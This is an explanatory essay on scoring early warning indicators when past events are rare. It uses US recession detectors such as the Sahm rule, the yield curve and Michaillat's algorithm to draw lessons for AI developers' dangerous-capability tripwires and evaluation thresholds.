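# Judging early warning indicators for dangerous AI capabilities when past cases are rare

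## What is a warning indicator, and what makes one good?

An early warning indicator is a measurement that people watch because they expect it to change before, or at the start of, an event they care about. Economists have built such indicators for recessions, currency crises and banking crises. Since late 2023, some AI developers have worked on something similar. They test new AI models for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as coaching a novice through making a biological weapon, and describe in advance the level of ability that would call for stronger safeguards.

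The obvious way to test an indicator is to check it against past events. Economists have few of these, since the United States has had only 15 recessions since 1929, and AI developers have none, because no AI catastrophe has occurred. Economists' experience with a short record is a sensible place to start, though some of what they know depends on having at least some past events to study.

### Indicator, threshold, event and response

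A warning system has four parts, which people often confuse when they argue about whether the system "works". The indicator is the measurement. The threshold is the value, or the described level, at which someone gives a warning. The event is what the warning is about, and the response is what people do when they are warned.

In *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (2019), the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the US government automatically send people money early in a recession. The indicator is the national unemployment rate, averaged over three months. The threshold is a rise of 0.50 percentage points above its low in the previous 12 months. The event is a recession, and the response is a round of payments worth 0.7% of GDP.

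*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the example of a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The event is an attack by someone who could not have managed it alone. The indicator could be an experiment in which volunteers without the relevant expertise, some with the model's help and some without, attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hard parts of the work but use a harmless substitute. The difference between the two groups' results is the model's uplift. The threshold is described in words, as the ability to advise a person with a college education and moderate resources well enough to give that person a substantial chance of success. Karnofsky's earlier primer for the Carnegie Endowment suggested figures, perhaps $50,000, six months and a chance above 10%. The response is to release the model only in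 forms from which a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft. A developer that cannot do this should not release or even store the model.

Sahm's threshold is a number on the same scale as the indicator, so anyone with the unemployment figures can see whether the economy has crossed it. But Karnofsky's threshold is a level of ability, which can't be measured directly. Testers measure a proxy, something easier to measure, and then someone has to judge whether the result means that the model has reached that level.

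### Hits, false alarms and missed cases

To score an indicator, an analyst divides the record into periods and marks, for each one, whether the indicator crossed its threshold and whether the event followed. Every period therefore falls into one of four cells. *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (Edison, 2000), a US Federal Reserve study, used this layout for currency crises.

| | Event follows within the window | No event follows |
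|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | A: hit | B: false alarm |
| **No warning** | C: missed case | D: quiet period |

The hit rate, A/(A+C), is the share of events that the indicator warned of. The false-alarm rate, B/(B+D), is the share of event-free periods in which the indicator gave a warning. The base rate, (A+C)/(A+B+C+D), is how often the event happens, whether or not the indicator gives a warning. The share of warnings that turn out to be right, A/(A+B), is what someone who has just received a warning will care about most.

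Filling in the table requires first deciding how long after a warning the event may come and still count. Edison allowed 24 months. This choice can turn a false alarm into a hit. Sahm lists one false alarm from the early postwar decades, in 1959, and adds that a recession followed six months later. With a 12-month window, that warning would be a hit. The table shows only whether the lead time, which is the time between warning and event, fell within the window.

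An indicator's rank also depends on whether signals are counted by month or by crisis. Edison counted months, so an indicator could give up to 24 correct signals for a single crisis. The real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for differences in prices) had the best ratio of good signals to false ones in the study, but it ranked 15th by the share of crises before which it gave at least one signal. It had stayed past its threshold for long stretches before some crises and given no signal before many others.

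Moving the threshold usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, 2018) illustrates this with British data, using the gap between the ratio of credit to GDP and its long-run trend as the indicator. A threshold of 9 percentage points catches both crises in the data, those of 1991 and 2007, but gives some false alarms. A threshold above 11.5 gives fewer false alarms but misses the 2007 crisis. A threshold below 9 gives more false alarms without catching any more crises. With two crises, the hit rate can only be 0, 50 or 100%. The US recession record has 15 events, which allows a finer measure, but each additional missed case still lowers the hit rate by nearly seven percentage points.

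### Why the base rate matters

Suppose that an indicator has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. How often is a warning right? Those two rates do not settle it. The answer also depends on the base rate, through Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Write *h* for the hit rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *b* for the base rate. The probability that the event follows a warning is

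*hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The numerator counts the warnings that come true, and the denominator counts all warnings. US recessions give a realistic value for *b*. *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) counts nine recessions since 1960, or about 14% a year. Starting the count in 1947 gives roughly 15%. The table below applies the same indicator to 1,000 imaginary years at that base rate and to another 1,000 at 1%.

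| | Base rate 15% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Years with the event | 150 | 10 |
| Hits (90% of those years) | 135 | 9 |
| Years without the event | 850 | 990 |
| False alarms (10% of those years) | 85 | 99 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 135 of 220, or 61% | 9 of 108, or 8% |

The indicator is the same in both columns, but in the second, 11 out of 12 warnings are false because there are far more quiet years in which it can give a false warning.

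A warning multiplies the odds of the event by *h*/*f*, which here is nine. Odds of 15 to 85 become 135 to 85, and odds of 1 to 99 become 9 to 99. Nine is high for a real indicator. The best ratio of false to good signals in Edison's larger sample was 0.26, which means a warning multiplies the odds by a little under four. If the hit rate stayed at 90%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.6% for warnings of the rarer event to be right 61% of the time. That is about one false alarm in 175 quiet years, and a record as short as the American one could not confirm that rate.

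A warning that is right 8% of the time raises the chance of the event from 1% to 8%, which may justify an expensive precaution if the harm is large enough. A year without a warning lowers the chance from 1% to about 0.1%. The 1% is only an illustration. Nobody can calculate a base rate for AI catastrophes from a record that contains none, and a rate that was right for last year's models might not hold for next year's.

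### Detecting a recession and predicting one

These calculations only work if someone can say afterwards whether the event happened. For US recessions, this is decided by the Business Cycle Dating Committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation. The US government publishes no chronology of its own. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, the committee looks for a significant fall in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. It weighs depth, spread and duration without a fixed formula, and an extreme reading on one can partly make up for a weaker reading on another. This is why the 2020 downturn counted as a recession even though it lasted only two months. The popular definition, two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, would have missed the 2001 recession.

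This care delays the committee's announcements. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*, the committee waits until it is confident that a recession has occurred before it dates the peak from which activity fell. For the six recessions since 1980, it announced the peak 4 to 12 months later. The 1991 and 2020 announcements each came after the recession had ended.

An indicator can therefore be useful even if it only detects a recession that is already under way. Sahm's indicator does this, and she acknowledges that it gives little advance warning. On the figures available at the time, unemployment crossed the threshold in April 2008, four months after the recession began and well before the committee's announcement that December. Prediction is harder. Sahm notes that financial-market measures such as the yield curve, which compares long-term with short-term interest rates, may predict recessions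 but tend to give more false alarms. An indicator should be scored according to its purpose, so a first signal two months into a recession counts as a success if the aim is detection but as a miss if the aim is prediction.

How much lead time is enough depends on the response. Stimulus payments can lift spending within a few months, so a detector is enough. Bank regulators need more time. Aldasoro and colleagues looked for signals up to three years ahead, and noted that the final year before a crisis may be too late for major preventive steps. Signals can also come too early to be useful. Aldasoro and colleagues add that a signal should be stable and easy to interpret. Growth in house prices is not stable, because it tends to slow shortly before a crisis, and policymakers cannot then tell a coming crisis from a welcome correction. Ease of interpretation matters because policymakers are likely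 to ignore a signal that makes no intuitive sense to them.

A test that shows an AI model already has a dangerous ability detects the ability but only predicts the harm that might follow. Safeguards can take a long time to build, so developers also need warning before a model has the ability. The Carnegie Endowment primer therefore recommends a buffer, with the response starting when tests suggest that the ability is near. A lower alert threshold serves this purpose by warning that a model may reach the capability threshold before the next assessment. The capability threshold is the level at which a model could contribute to severe harm without added safeguards.

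### Tripwires for dangerous capabilities

A tripwire is a threshold with a response decided in advance. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes it as an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and will delay release or further development if necessary. By December 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published relatively detailed policies of this kind, though Karnofsky observed that they gave little explanation of how they had chosen the capabilities. Karnofsky's own criteria include a plausible route from the capability to the harm and some prospect that the capability will arrive soon. The safeguards must also be difficult to put in place, because if a quick, cheap measure would remove the risk, a developer can take it at once without a tripwire.

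Difficult safeguards can discourage a company from declaring that it has reached the threshold that triggers them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI's analysis of the policy Anthropic rewrote in February 2026, gives this incentive as one of the company's reasons for the rewrite. The statisticians who publish the unemployment rate have no comparable stake in whether it crosses Sahm's threshold.

The event is also harder to define than a recession. Karnofsky looked for threats with a substantial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $10 billion, or a nontrivial likelihood of one costing more than $100 billion. But some of the harms on his list, such as the systematic manipulation of an election, have no obvious price. Whether an ability leads to harm also depends on conditions outside the model, such as how tightly suppliers restrict access to synthetic DNA. And the definition concerns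 the harm a model would risk if its developer released it widely without safeguards. When a tripwire works, the developer adds the safeguards and the harm may never come, which makes the warning look like a false alarm.

Better tests reduce the uncertainty but don't remove it. Karnofsky proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model could pass such a test and still not raise the risk outside the laboratory, but no practical test would be left to show this, and Karnofsky argued that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability. With easier tests, a tester may miss an ability by prompting the model badly, or credit the model with an ability it lacks because it has memorised similar tasks.

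When economists disagree about whether two months of falling activity make a recession, a committee decides, but no body has that role for AI catastrophes. Cells A and C of the table are also both empty, so the hit rate of any AI tripwire is currently zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

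## How well have recession indicators worked in real time?

A recession indicator's hit rate depends on which figures an economist uses to calculate it. Statistical agencies revise their data for years after publication, and economists adjust their rules once they know which downturns became recessions. An indicator can therefore look excellent today even though it was little help at the time.

Hamilton (2010) recommended two ways around this in *Calling Recessions in Real Time*. An economist can use archived figures to work out what a rule would have shown on each date, given only the data published by then. Better still, the economist can publish the rule's readings as they arrive and be judged on them. Hamilton had been doing this online since 2005 with an index based on GDP.

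### The delay a detector has to beat

A detector has to be quicker than the NBER's committee. Michaillat (2026), in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, counts from the first month of each recession and finds that the committee took 6.3 months on average to announce the six recessions since 1980. The quickest announcement took 3 months, in 2020. The slowest took 11 months, for the recession that began in January 2008. (Counting from the peak, as the NBER does, adds a month to each.)

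The committee also never gives a false alarm, but only because a downturn officially becomes a recession when the committee says so. A formula has to be faster while making few mistakes, and it also needs time to become certain. Michaillat built an algorithm that searches through thousands of combinations of unemployment and job-vacancy data, then tested it on each recession since 1978 using only data from before that recession. Its first warnings came an average of 5.2 months before the committee's announcements. But it took 4.8 months from the start of a recession to reach a probability of 100%, only a month and a half faster than the committee.

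### How revisions improve the record

Revisions to GDP figures can change a rule's record, as they did for 2001. By the end of January 2002, someone watching for two consecutive quarters of falling GDP would have seen only one, followed by growth of 0.2%, in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2002). The bureau, which compiles US GDP, revised the whole year that July. In the table below, the figures for the first three quarters come from Cheng (2002), *Latest figures expose 'new economy' hoax*, and the revised fourth-quarter figure comes from the bureau's *Summary of the Revisions to the National Income and Product Accounts*. All are annual rates.

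| Quarter of 2001 | Growth as published by January 2002 | Growth after the July 2002 revision |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.3% | −0.6% |
| Second | 0.3% | −1.6% |
| Third | −1.3% | −0.3% |
| Fourth | 0.2% | 2.7% |

The two-quarter rule gives no signal in the first column, but in the second, GDP has fallen for two quarters by the end of June 2001. An economist evaluating the rule in late 2002 could have credited it with a warning about five months before the NBER's announcement in November 2001, even though nobody received that warning at the time. Later revisions broke up the run of declines, so the two-quarter definition now counts as having missed the 2001 recession.

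In 2022, US GDP figures gave a false alarm of recession that a later revision removed. That July, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product, Second Quarter 2022 (Advance Estimate)* (2022) reported a second-quarter fall of 0.9%, after a fall of 1.6% in the first quarter. The announcement set off a long public argument about whether the country was in recession. In *The Sahm rule*, a newsletter post from that December, Sahm counted thirteen two-quarter declines since the Second World War and said that only the one in 2022 had come outside an official recession. Axios' *About that 2022 "technical recession"* (2024) called that decline "a statistical illusion" after the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *2024 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2024) changed the second-quarter figure, by then a fall of 0.6%, to growth of 0.3%. No other quarter from 2019 to 2023 switched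 between a fall and a rise in that update.

So the 2002 revision credited the two-quarter rule with a correct call it had not made in real time, and the 2024 revision removed one of its mistakes. Revisions can also worsen a rule's record, as the later changes to 2001 did, but a test on revised data will always miss some of the difficulty users faced. When Marcelle Chauvet and Hamilton tested their GDP index on archived figures instead of revised ones, its reliability fell considerably. They then waited an extra quarter before making any call, which made the index more reliable but slower.

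### The yield curve

Financial market indicators avoid the revision problem because past interest rates are not revised. The best known is the yield curve. Lenders usually want a higher interest rate for a ten-year government bond than for a three-month one. When the three-month rate is higher, the curve is inverted.

The usual explanation for why an inverted yield curve precedes recessions is based on what investors expect interest rates to do. A ten-year yield is roughly the average short-term rate that investors expect over the ten years, plus a premium for tying up their money. If the short-term rate is 5%, investors expect it to average 3.5% and the premium is half a point, the ten-year yield will be 4%, which is one point below the short-term rate, so the curve is inverted. Investors often expect rates to fall because they expect a recession, in which the Federal Reserve, the US central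 bank, would cut them. High short-term rates can also help cause a recession by making borrowing expensive. But the curve can also invert because investors expect inflation to fall without a recession, which would lead them to expect rate cuts too.

The record before 2022 was good, though less consistent than its reputation suggests. Most models based on the yield curve signaled the 1990 recession poorly in real time. The curve inverted again in August 2006, when the three-month rate was above the ten-year rate, 17 months before the next recession began. Many observers discounted that signal because the three-month rate was still lower than it had been before any recession since 1960. Rudebusch and Williams (2008), in *Forecasting Recessions*, found that a simple real-time model based on the yield curve predicted recessions a few quarters ahead better than professional forecasters did. Such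 models were known to give false alarms, but King, Levin and Perli (2007), at the Federal Reserve, found far fewer when they added a measure of the extra interest companies pay to borrow.

How an indicator with this record could go wrong in 2008 is easiest to see in a model by Jonathan Wright, also of the Federal Reserve, whose readings a website published every week from April 2006 to August 2008. The model gives the probability of a recession at some point in the next four quarters:

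*P* = Φ(−2.17 − 0.76 × (ten-year yield − three-month yield) + 0.35 × federal funds rate).

The federal funds rate is the short-term rate that the Federal Reserve steers. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. In April 2007, the funds rate was about 5.25% and the ten-year yield was about 0.4 points below the three-month yield. With those values, the sum in brackets is −0.03, which gives a probability of 49%. In August 2008, the funds rate was 2% and the ten-year yield was about two points above the three-month yield, so the sum is −2.99 and the probability is about 0.1%.

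The published readings followed the same path, peaking at 50% on April 4, 2007, and then falling steadily. The final version of Hamilton's review, published in 2011 and quoted by Michaillat, gives 0.1% for August 20, 2008. The 2010 draft printed 10%, which does not fit the formula. The Federal Reserve had cut rates in the meantime because the economy was in trouble, and in this model lower short-term rates mean a lower recession risk.

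Whether the model failed depends on when someone looked at it. The recession began nine months after the April 2007 peak, so a 50% threshold would have given a well-timed warning, though only for about a week. In August 2008, when the country was already in the eighth month of a recession, the model showed almost no risk of one in the coming year.

The yield curve inverted again in 2022, as the Federal Reserve raised rates to fight inflation. That November, its staff economists put the chance of a recession within a year at almost 50%, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Fed Staff Warn Chance of Recession Now Near 50%* (2022), but no recession came. In August 2024, the economics blog Econbrowser (2024) estimated a 35% chance of recession for that November, using a model based on the gap between the ten-year yield and the federal funds rate. Adding an index of financial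 conditions made the model fit past recessions better and cut the probability to 7%. By 2026, the 2022 inversion was a false alarm under any forecast window these models use.

### What the detectors showed in 2008

In 1988 the economists James Stock and Mark Watson started publishing monthly recession probabilities for the present and the months ahead. According to Hamilton, their forecast for six months ahead stayed below 50% throughout the 1990 recession. Their estimate of whether a recession was already under way did better, and indicated the 1990 recession by that November, five months before the NBER announced it. In July 2001 they reported a 76% probability that the economy had been in recession in May, four months before the NBER announced that recession.

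The recession that began in January 2008 was a harder test. Hamilton's review covers several methods whose readings economists published, or could have published, at the time.

| Method | When it signalled that a recession had begun |
|---|---|
| Employment in 48 states | April 2008 |
| Unemployment rate | By early September 2008 |
| Thresholds for employment, industrial production and unemployment | October 2008 |
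| *NBER announcement* | *December 2008* |
| GDP | January 2009 |
| Four monthly indicators combined | January 2009 |

The GDP method is Chauvet and Hamilton's own index, and Hamilton defended its late call as right given the data available at the time. Those data showed slight falls in GDP in the last quarter of 2007 and the third quarter of 2008, but growth of 0.9% and 2.8% in the two quarters between. In October 2008 the index stood at 46.9%, below the 65% threshold for declaring a recession. It reached 88.4% only in January 2009, after a quarter in which GDP fell by 3.9%. By then, Hamilton concedes, everyone knew the economy was in a severe downturn.

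The four-indicator model, by Chauvet and Jeremy Piger, used industrial production, income, sales and employment. It signals a recession only after the estimated probability of one has stayed above 80% for three consecutive months. The first estimates for September and October 2008, 99.2% and 16.1%, show why the rule is so cautious. This caution prevented a false reading from the October figure, but the model signaled the recession a month after the NBER had declared it.

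Edward Leamer's thresholds, in the third row, were misleading in August. Leamer concluded then that the data through June did not yet show a recession, and that they would only if conditions became much worse. Conditions did become much worse, and the thresholds clearly signaled a recession by October 19.

The two methods at the top of the table signalled first, but this does not show that economists had a good detector in 2008. With this many methods running, some will be early by luck, and someone reading them in the summer of 2008 could not have known which to believe. Hamilton, who helped build both of the early methods, declined to treat their success as proof of a good detector. He would not have let the unemployment model announce the next recession automatically, because the unemployment rate behaves differently from one business cycle to the next as the workforce changes. The state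 model reached near-certainty partly because it treated the 48 states as almost separate pieces of evidence once their shared recessions were accounted for.

### The Sahm rule in July 2024

The Sahm rule avoids much of the trouble with revisions. Sahm, in *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, uses the unemployment rate as it stood each month, and the government changes that rate only slightly, in an annual update of its seasonal adjustments. Write *u*(*t*) for the average unemployment rate over the three months ending in month *t*. The rule gives a signal when

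*u*(*t*) − min[*u*(*t*−1), …, *u*(*t*−12)] ≥ 0.50 percentage points.

Sahm chose the half-point threshold by looking at past American recessions, and told Paul Krugman that there was "nothing magical" about that number (*An Interview With Claudia Sahm*, 2025).

The rule's record up to 2024 was strong. The Congressional Research Service found that it had triggered by the fourth month of all nine recessions since 1960. Michaillat quotes an average delay of 2.7 months and a maximum of 7, so the two sources disagree about the slowest case, but in both the rule is much faster than the NBER on average. When the rule triggered in 2024, *This recession indicator is flashing red* (Daniel, 2024) gave it an "accuracy rate" of 100% for recessions since the early 1970s. That is a hit rate, which leaves out false alarms. The Congressional Research Service lists one in November 1976, with no recession during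 or after it, and signals in 1959 and 1969 that came before the recessions started.

The unemployment rate was 4.0%, 4.1% and 4.3% in May, June and July 2024, an average of 4.13%. DatasetIQ's *The Sahm Rule Explained* (2026) puts the lowest three-month average of the previous year at 3.60%, which gives a reading of 0.53. The indicator had been rising, from 0.30 in March to 0.43 in June, but it only narrowly crossed the 0.50 threshold. If unemployment had stayed at 4.1% in July, the reading would have been 0.47. Under Sahm's original proposal, that difference would have decided whether the government sent out a round of payments.

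Sahm had expected something like this. In the December 2022 newsletter post, she called the rule "an empirical regularity" and wrote that if it was ever going to break, it would be in the following year. In the scenario she described, unemployment would rise by half a point and then stop at around 4%. She reasoned that the unusual savings households had built up during the pandemic could keep them spending even if some people lost their jobs. She expected the rule to trigger in mid-2023, about a year before it did.

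When the July figures came out, Sahm said live on the radio that her rule pointed to a recession but that she did not think there was one (Marketplace, 2024). She noted that household income was still growing and consumer spending was holding up. But she still thought that the odds of a recession were rising and that the Federal Reserve should already have started cutting rates.

Sahm was right, though people tend to say "this time is different" about any inconvenient warning. Observers also had a sensible reason to discount the inverted yield curve in 2006, and a recession followed. Sahm's case was stronger because she had described in advance how the rule might fail. She could also point out that GDP had grown at a rate of 2.8% in the latest quarter and that employers were still adding jobs.

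Her main explanation was labour supply. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that is looking for work, so it rises when people lose their jobs, but also when immigrants or people returning to work start looking for jobs. Only job losses feed the usual spiral, in which people who lose their jobs spend less and other businesses then lay off workers. In July 2024, about 420,000 people joined a labour force of roughly 170 million. If none of them had found work yet, they would have raised the unemployment rate by nearly a quarter of a point. The actual effect must have been smaller, but the whole rise that month was only 0.2 points.

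But labour supply can't be the full explanation. The Congressional Research Service calculated that people who had lost their jobs accounted for almost two-thirds of the increase in unemployment over the previous year, and people entering or re-entering the labour force for about a third. It also noted that unemployment had started unusually low, so part of the rise could have been a return to normal. Michaillat's algorithm, which uses job vacancies as well as unemployment, also wrongly signalled a recession during the same slowdown, and an influx of jobseekers does not obviously explain why employers would advertise fewer jobs.

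The labour market later turned out to have been weaker than it looked. Sahm revisited the episode in February 2026 in *A Year With No Jobs*, published in her newsletter, Stay-At-Home Macro. In July 2024, people had doubted the signal partly because employers reported adding 114,000 jobs that month. A preliminary government estimate has since lowered job growth by about 76,000 a month for the year from April 2024. On that evidence, the rule had detected a real weakening of the labour market, and the payroll figures were misleading. The signal still belongs in the false-alarm cell because there was no recession.

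### How independent were the indicators?

Between 2022 and 2024, the two-quarter GDP rule, the yield curve and the Sahm rule all pointed to a recession that never came. If each has a false-alarm rate of 10% a year, as in the earlier illustration, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that a given indicator gives at least one false alarm in three years without a recession is 27%, and the chance that all three do is about 2%. This estimate is rough, since people noticed these three indicators partly because they failed, but a shared cause is still more likely than coincidence.

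The pandemic is the obvious candidate for a common cause. Leonhardt (2024), in *Every Rule Has Its Exception*, described the Sahm rule as one of several recession indicators that no longer seemed reliable in the post-pandemic economy. The pandemic disrupted supply chains and drove millions of people out of the labour force, and many of them came back slowly. Inflation rose, the Federal Reserve raised rates sharply, and the yield curve inverted. Unemployment then climbed from an unusually low level as more people looked for work. The GDP signal is the most likely to have had a separate cause, since much of it was a measurement error that the 2024 revision removed.

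Indicators that are measured separately can still be wrong at the same time. Unemployment figures come from a survey of households and vacancy figures from a survey of employers, so a sampling error in one should not appear in the other. The version of Michaillat's algorithm that detected the recessions of 2001, 2008 and 2020 ahead of the NBER benefited from this. But both surveys cover the same labour market. When that market cooled in an unusual way in 2023 and 2024, both sets of figures moved as they would in a recession, and the algorithm gave its only false alarm. New versions of the Sahm rule have the same limitation. Employ America, a policy research group, described one that uses state unemployment rates and another that combines unemployment with vacancies, but both overlap heavily with the original.

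Treating related signals as independent can cause a large error. In the earlier illustration, one warning raised the probability of a recession from 15% to 61%. Three independent warnings of the same quality would multiply the odds by 729 and raise the probability to more than 99%. If the second and third warnings only repeat the first, the probability stays at 61%. Real indicators fall between these extremes, and working out where takes more than one episode like 2022 to 2024.

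## Why can a rule fit every past recession and still fail?

*Has the Recession Started?* (Michaillat and Saez, September 2024) presented a rule that had detected all 15 US recessions since 1929 without a false alarm. The rule gave a 48% chance that another had begun by August 2024, but no recession came.

A perfect record on past recessions is weaker evidence than it looks, because economists usually choose a rule after seeing the record. If the rule misses a recession, they can adjust its threshold until it fits. Overfitting means tuning a rule so closely to past cases that it captures coincidences as well as what the cases have in common. The coincidences don't repeat, and with only 15 recessions it is hard to tell them from the real pattern.

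### How many rules fit the record?

Many rules can fit every past recession. Sikand and Zhang (2026), in *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data*, measured how far GDP, as first published, had fallen below its recent peak. They created 4,356 indicators by varying how much they smoothed the figures, how far back they looked for the peak, and whether they measured the fall in absolute or percentage terms. They tried each indicator with 2,500 thresholds, for a total of nearly 11 million rules. They reported that 137,457 of these rules, about one in 80, identified all 12 recessions from 1947 to 2021 with no false alarms.

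Rules that give the same signals on past data can give different signals on future data. Sikand and Zhang repeated their search using only data through the end of 2004, which covered ten recessions. Their procedure selected one rule, which had detected those recessions an average of one month after they began. Between 2005 and 2025 it gave four false alarms. Only two recessions began in those years, so at most a third of its warnings were correct. Its threshold was a fall in smoothed GDP of only about 0.09%. A threshold that low had caused no false alarms before 2005, but there was no guarantee that later expansions would be as smooth.

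A search on data up to the end of 2014 did better. It produced five rules that all detected the 2020 recession a month after it began and gave no false alarms. But a single recession is a weak test, especially one as sudden as 2020's.

The figure of 137,457 overstates how many different rules fit, because many are near copies. A rule with a threshold of 0.0015 and one with a threshold of 0.0016 will nearly always give the same warnings. The search method comes from *Early and Accurate Recession Detection Using Classifiers on the Anticipation-Precision Frontier* (Michaillat, 2025), an earlier version of the 2026 paper on his recession algorithm. Michaillat found 2,343,752 "perfect" rules built from 65,952 indicators, or about 36 thresholds for each indicator. The indicators overlap too, since he made all of them from the same two data series, unemployment and job vacancies. The effective number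 of rules must be far smaller than two million, but nobody knows how much smaller.

Rules also didn't need good timing to count as "perfect". In the 2025 version, a rule qualified if it gave exactly 15 signals between 1929 and 2021. Michaillat matched the signals to the recessions in order and removed badly timed rules at a later stage. One qualifying rule was early by an average of 273 months, or more than 22 years. Sikand and Zhang followed the same method, so their count probably includes some badly timed rules.

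Michaillat checked for overfitting by looking for rules that would "detect" the deaths of the fifteen current or former First Ladies who died between 1929 and 2021. None came close. This is good evidence that the search can't fit just any set of dates and that unemployment and vacancies carry information about recessions, but it doesn't help in choosing among the rules that fit past recessions.

### How past data set the thresholds

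Simpler rules have fewer settings, but economists choose those settings using the same record. According to Michaillat and Saez, the Sahm rule's half-point threshold is the lowest that gives no false alarms between 1960 and 2022. In June 2003 the unemployment indicator reached half a point and no recession followed, so a lower threshold would have given a false alarm.

Michaillat and Saez set their own thresholds in a similar way. They took the Sahm indicator and a matching measurement of how far the vacancy rate has fallen below its 12-month high. Their own indicator, *x*, is the smaller of the two, so it rises only if both measurements do. In 2003 it reached 0.28 percentage points without a recession, so they put the lower threshold at 0.3. In the recession that began in 1960 it peaked at 0.81, and a threshold above that would have missed the recession, so they put the upper threshold at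 0.8. They assumed that the true threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere between these two values. The probability of a recession is then

*p* = (*x* − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3).

In August 2024 the indicator stood at 0.54, which gives 48%.

Each threshold therefore depends on a single episode. When Michaillat and Saez extended the data back to 1929, they had to lower the upper threshold to 0.6 to avoid missing the 1937 recession. That change alone raised the probability of recession in August 2024 from 48% to 80%.

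The Sahm rule fails under the same extension. Raising its threshold to 0.6 would exclude 1959, but the unemployment indicator reached about 4 points in 1934 with no recession and peaked at only 1.5 in the 1990 recession, so no threshold can exclude 1934 and still include 1990. Rounding can also matter when a reading is close to the threshold. With the exact unemployment rate instead of the rounded official one, the Sahm reading for July 2024 would have been 0.49, just below the rule's 0.5 threshold.

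### What 12 hits in 12 can show

Suppose someone fixed a rule in advance and it then detected 12 recessions out of 12. If its true hit rate is *p* and the recessions are independent, the chance of this record is *p*¹², which is about 5% when *p* is 78%. By the usual standard of one-sided 95% confidence, the perfect record therefore only rules out hit rates below 78%. A rule that misses about one recession in five could have produced it. The limit is 82% for 15 hits out of 15 and 61% for 6 out of 6.

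These figures make no allowance for searching. If someone tries *m* rules that all have the same true hit rate and make unrelated errors, the chance that at least one gets 12 out of 12 is

1 − (1 − *p*¹²)^*m*.

Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the lowest hit rate that is still compatible with the best rule's perfect record.

| Independent rules tried | Lowest compatible hit rate |
|---|---|
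| 1 | 78% |
| 20 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 44% |

After a search through 1,000 independent rules, a perfect record can't exclude a rule that misses more than half of all recessions. Real searches are less misleading, because near copies of a rule add little to *m* and a rule must also avoid false alarms to count as perfect. But since the effective number of rules is unknown, nobody can say how far below 78% the right figure is.

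The record contains hundreds of months without a recession, but few of them test whether a rule gives false alarms. In most of them, unemployment was steady or falling, and hardly any rule would have given a warning. The near misses that do test a rule, such as 1934, 1959 and 2003, are rare, as recessions are.

### Testing on recessions held back

The standard remedy is an out-of-sample test. An economist hides some of the recessions, chooses a rule using the others, and checks it on the hidden ones. This doesn't work when there are no past events to hide. Michaillat made such tests the centre of his October 2026 version.

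1. It builds 95,832 indicators. There are 22 ways to smooth a series, 18 periods over which to look for the last high or low, and 11 ways to scale the change, which makes 4,356 indicators each for unemployment and vacancies. Pairing the two and combining them in 22 ways gives the total.
2. It looks for two thresholds for each indicator. Crossing the lower one is an early warning. Between the two, the recession probability rises from 0 to 100%, and crossing the upper one is a final warning. If no pair of thresholds separates the recessions from everything else, the algorithm drops the indicator. With data to the end of 2025, 1,028 remain. Michaillat calls an indicator with its thresholds a classifier.
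3. It has 34 methods for choosing among the survivors. They rank classifiers by how soon they warn, how soon they reach certainty, how wide the gap is between their thresholds, or how accurate they are. For each of these four qualities, a method can take the best 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 classifiers, which makes 28 methods. Six more look for the best trade-offs between two qualities.
4. It tests the methods on seven successive periods, starting with 1973–1977. In each test, a method sees only the data from before the period.
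5. Before each new period, it picks the method with the best average score so far and uses that method's choice.

The score measures how far each month's forecast was from the correct probability, which is 100% during a recession and 0% otherwise. The penalty for forecasting a 40% chance of recession is therefore roughly 0.6 points in a recession month, but 0.4 in any month of the 2022 to 2025 test, when there was no recession.

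Michaillat reports results from 1978, when the NBER set up its dating committee. The table gives the month of each warning.

| Recession began | Early warning | Final warning | NBER announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1980 | February 1980 | June 1980 | June 1980 |
| August 1981 | November 1981 | June 1982 | January 1982 |
| August 1990 | August 1990 | November 1990 | April 1991 |
| April 2001 | April 2001 | July 2001 | November 2001 |
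| January 2008 | April 2008 | August 2008 | December 2008 |
| March 2020 | April 2020 | May 2020 | June 2020 |

The early warnings came two to eight months before the NBER's announcements, with an average lead of 5.2 months. The final warnings were less impressive, and in 1982 the algorithm became certain five months after the NBER had announced the recession.

The algorithm then gave a false alarm. The probability rose above zero in October 2023, reached 100% in July 2024 and did not return to zero until January 2025. The algorithm had been using the same classifier since 1995, and it had passed three tests in a row.

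Those tests were easier than they looked. Of the 1,930 classifiers with perfect records in 1995, the 2001 recession eliminated 13 and the 2008 recession eliminated none. These results showed Michaillat that unemployment and vacancies were good data to use, but gave him almost no reason to prefer one classifier to another. The pandemic recession eliminated about a fifth of the remaining classifiers, and the slowdown of 2023 and 2024 eliminated almost a third of the rest, including the one in use. Although it was not a recession, the slowdown gave the algorithm more information than any recession since the early 1980s.

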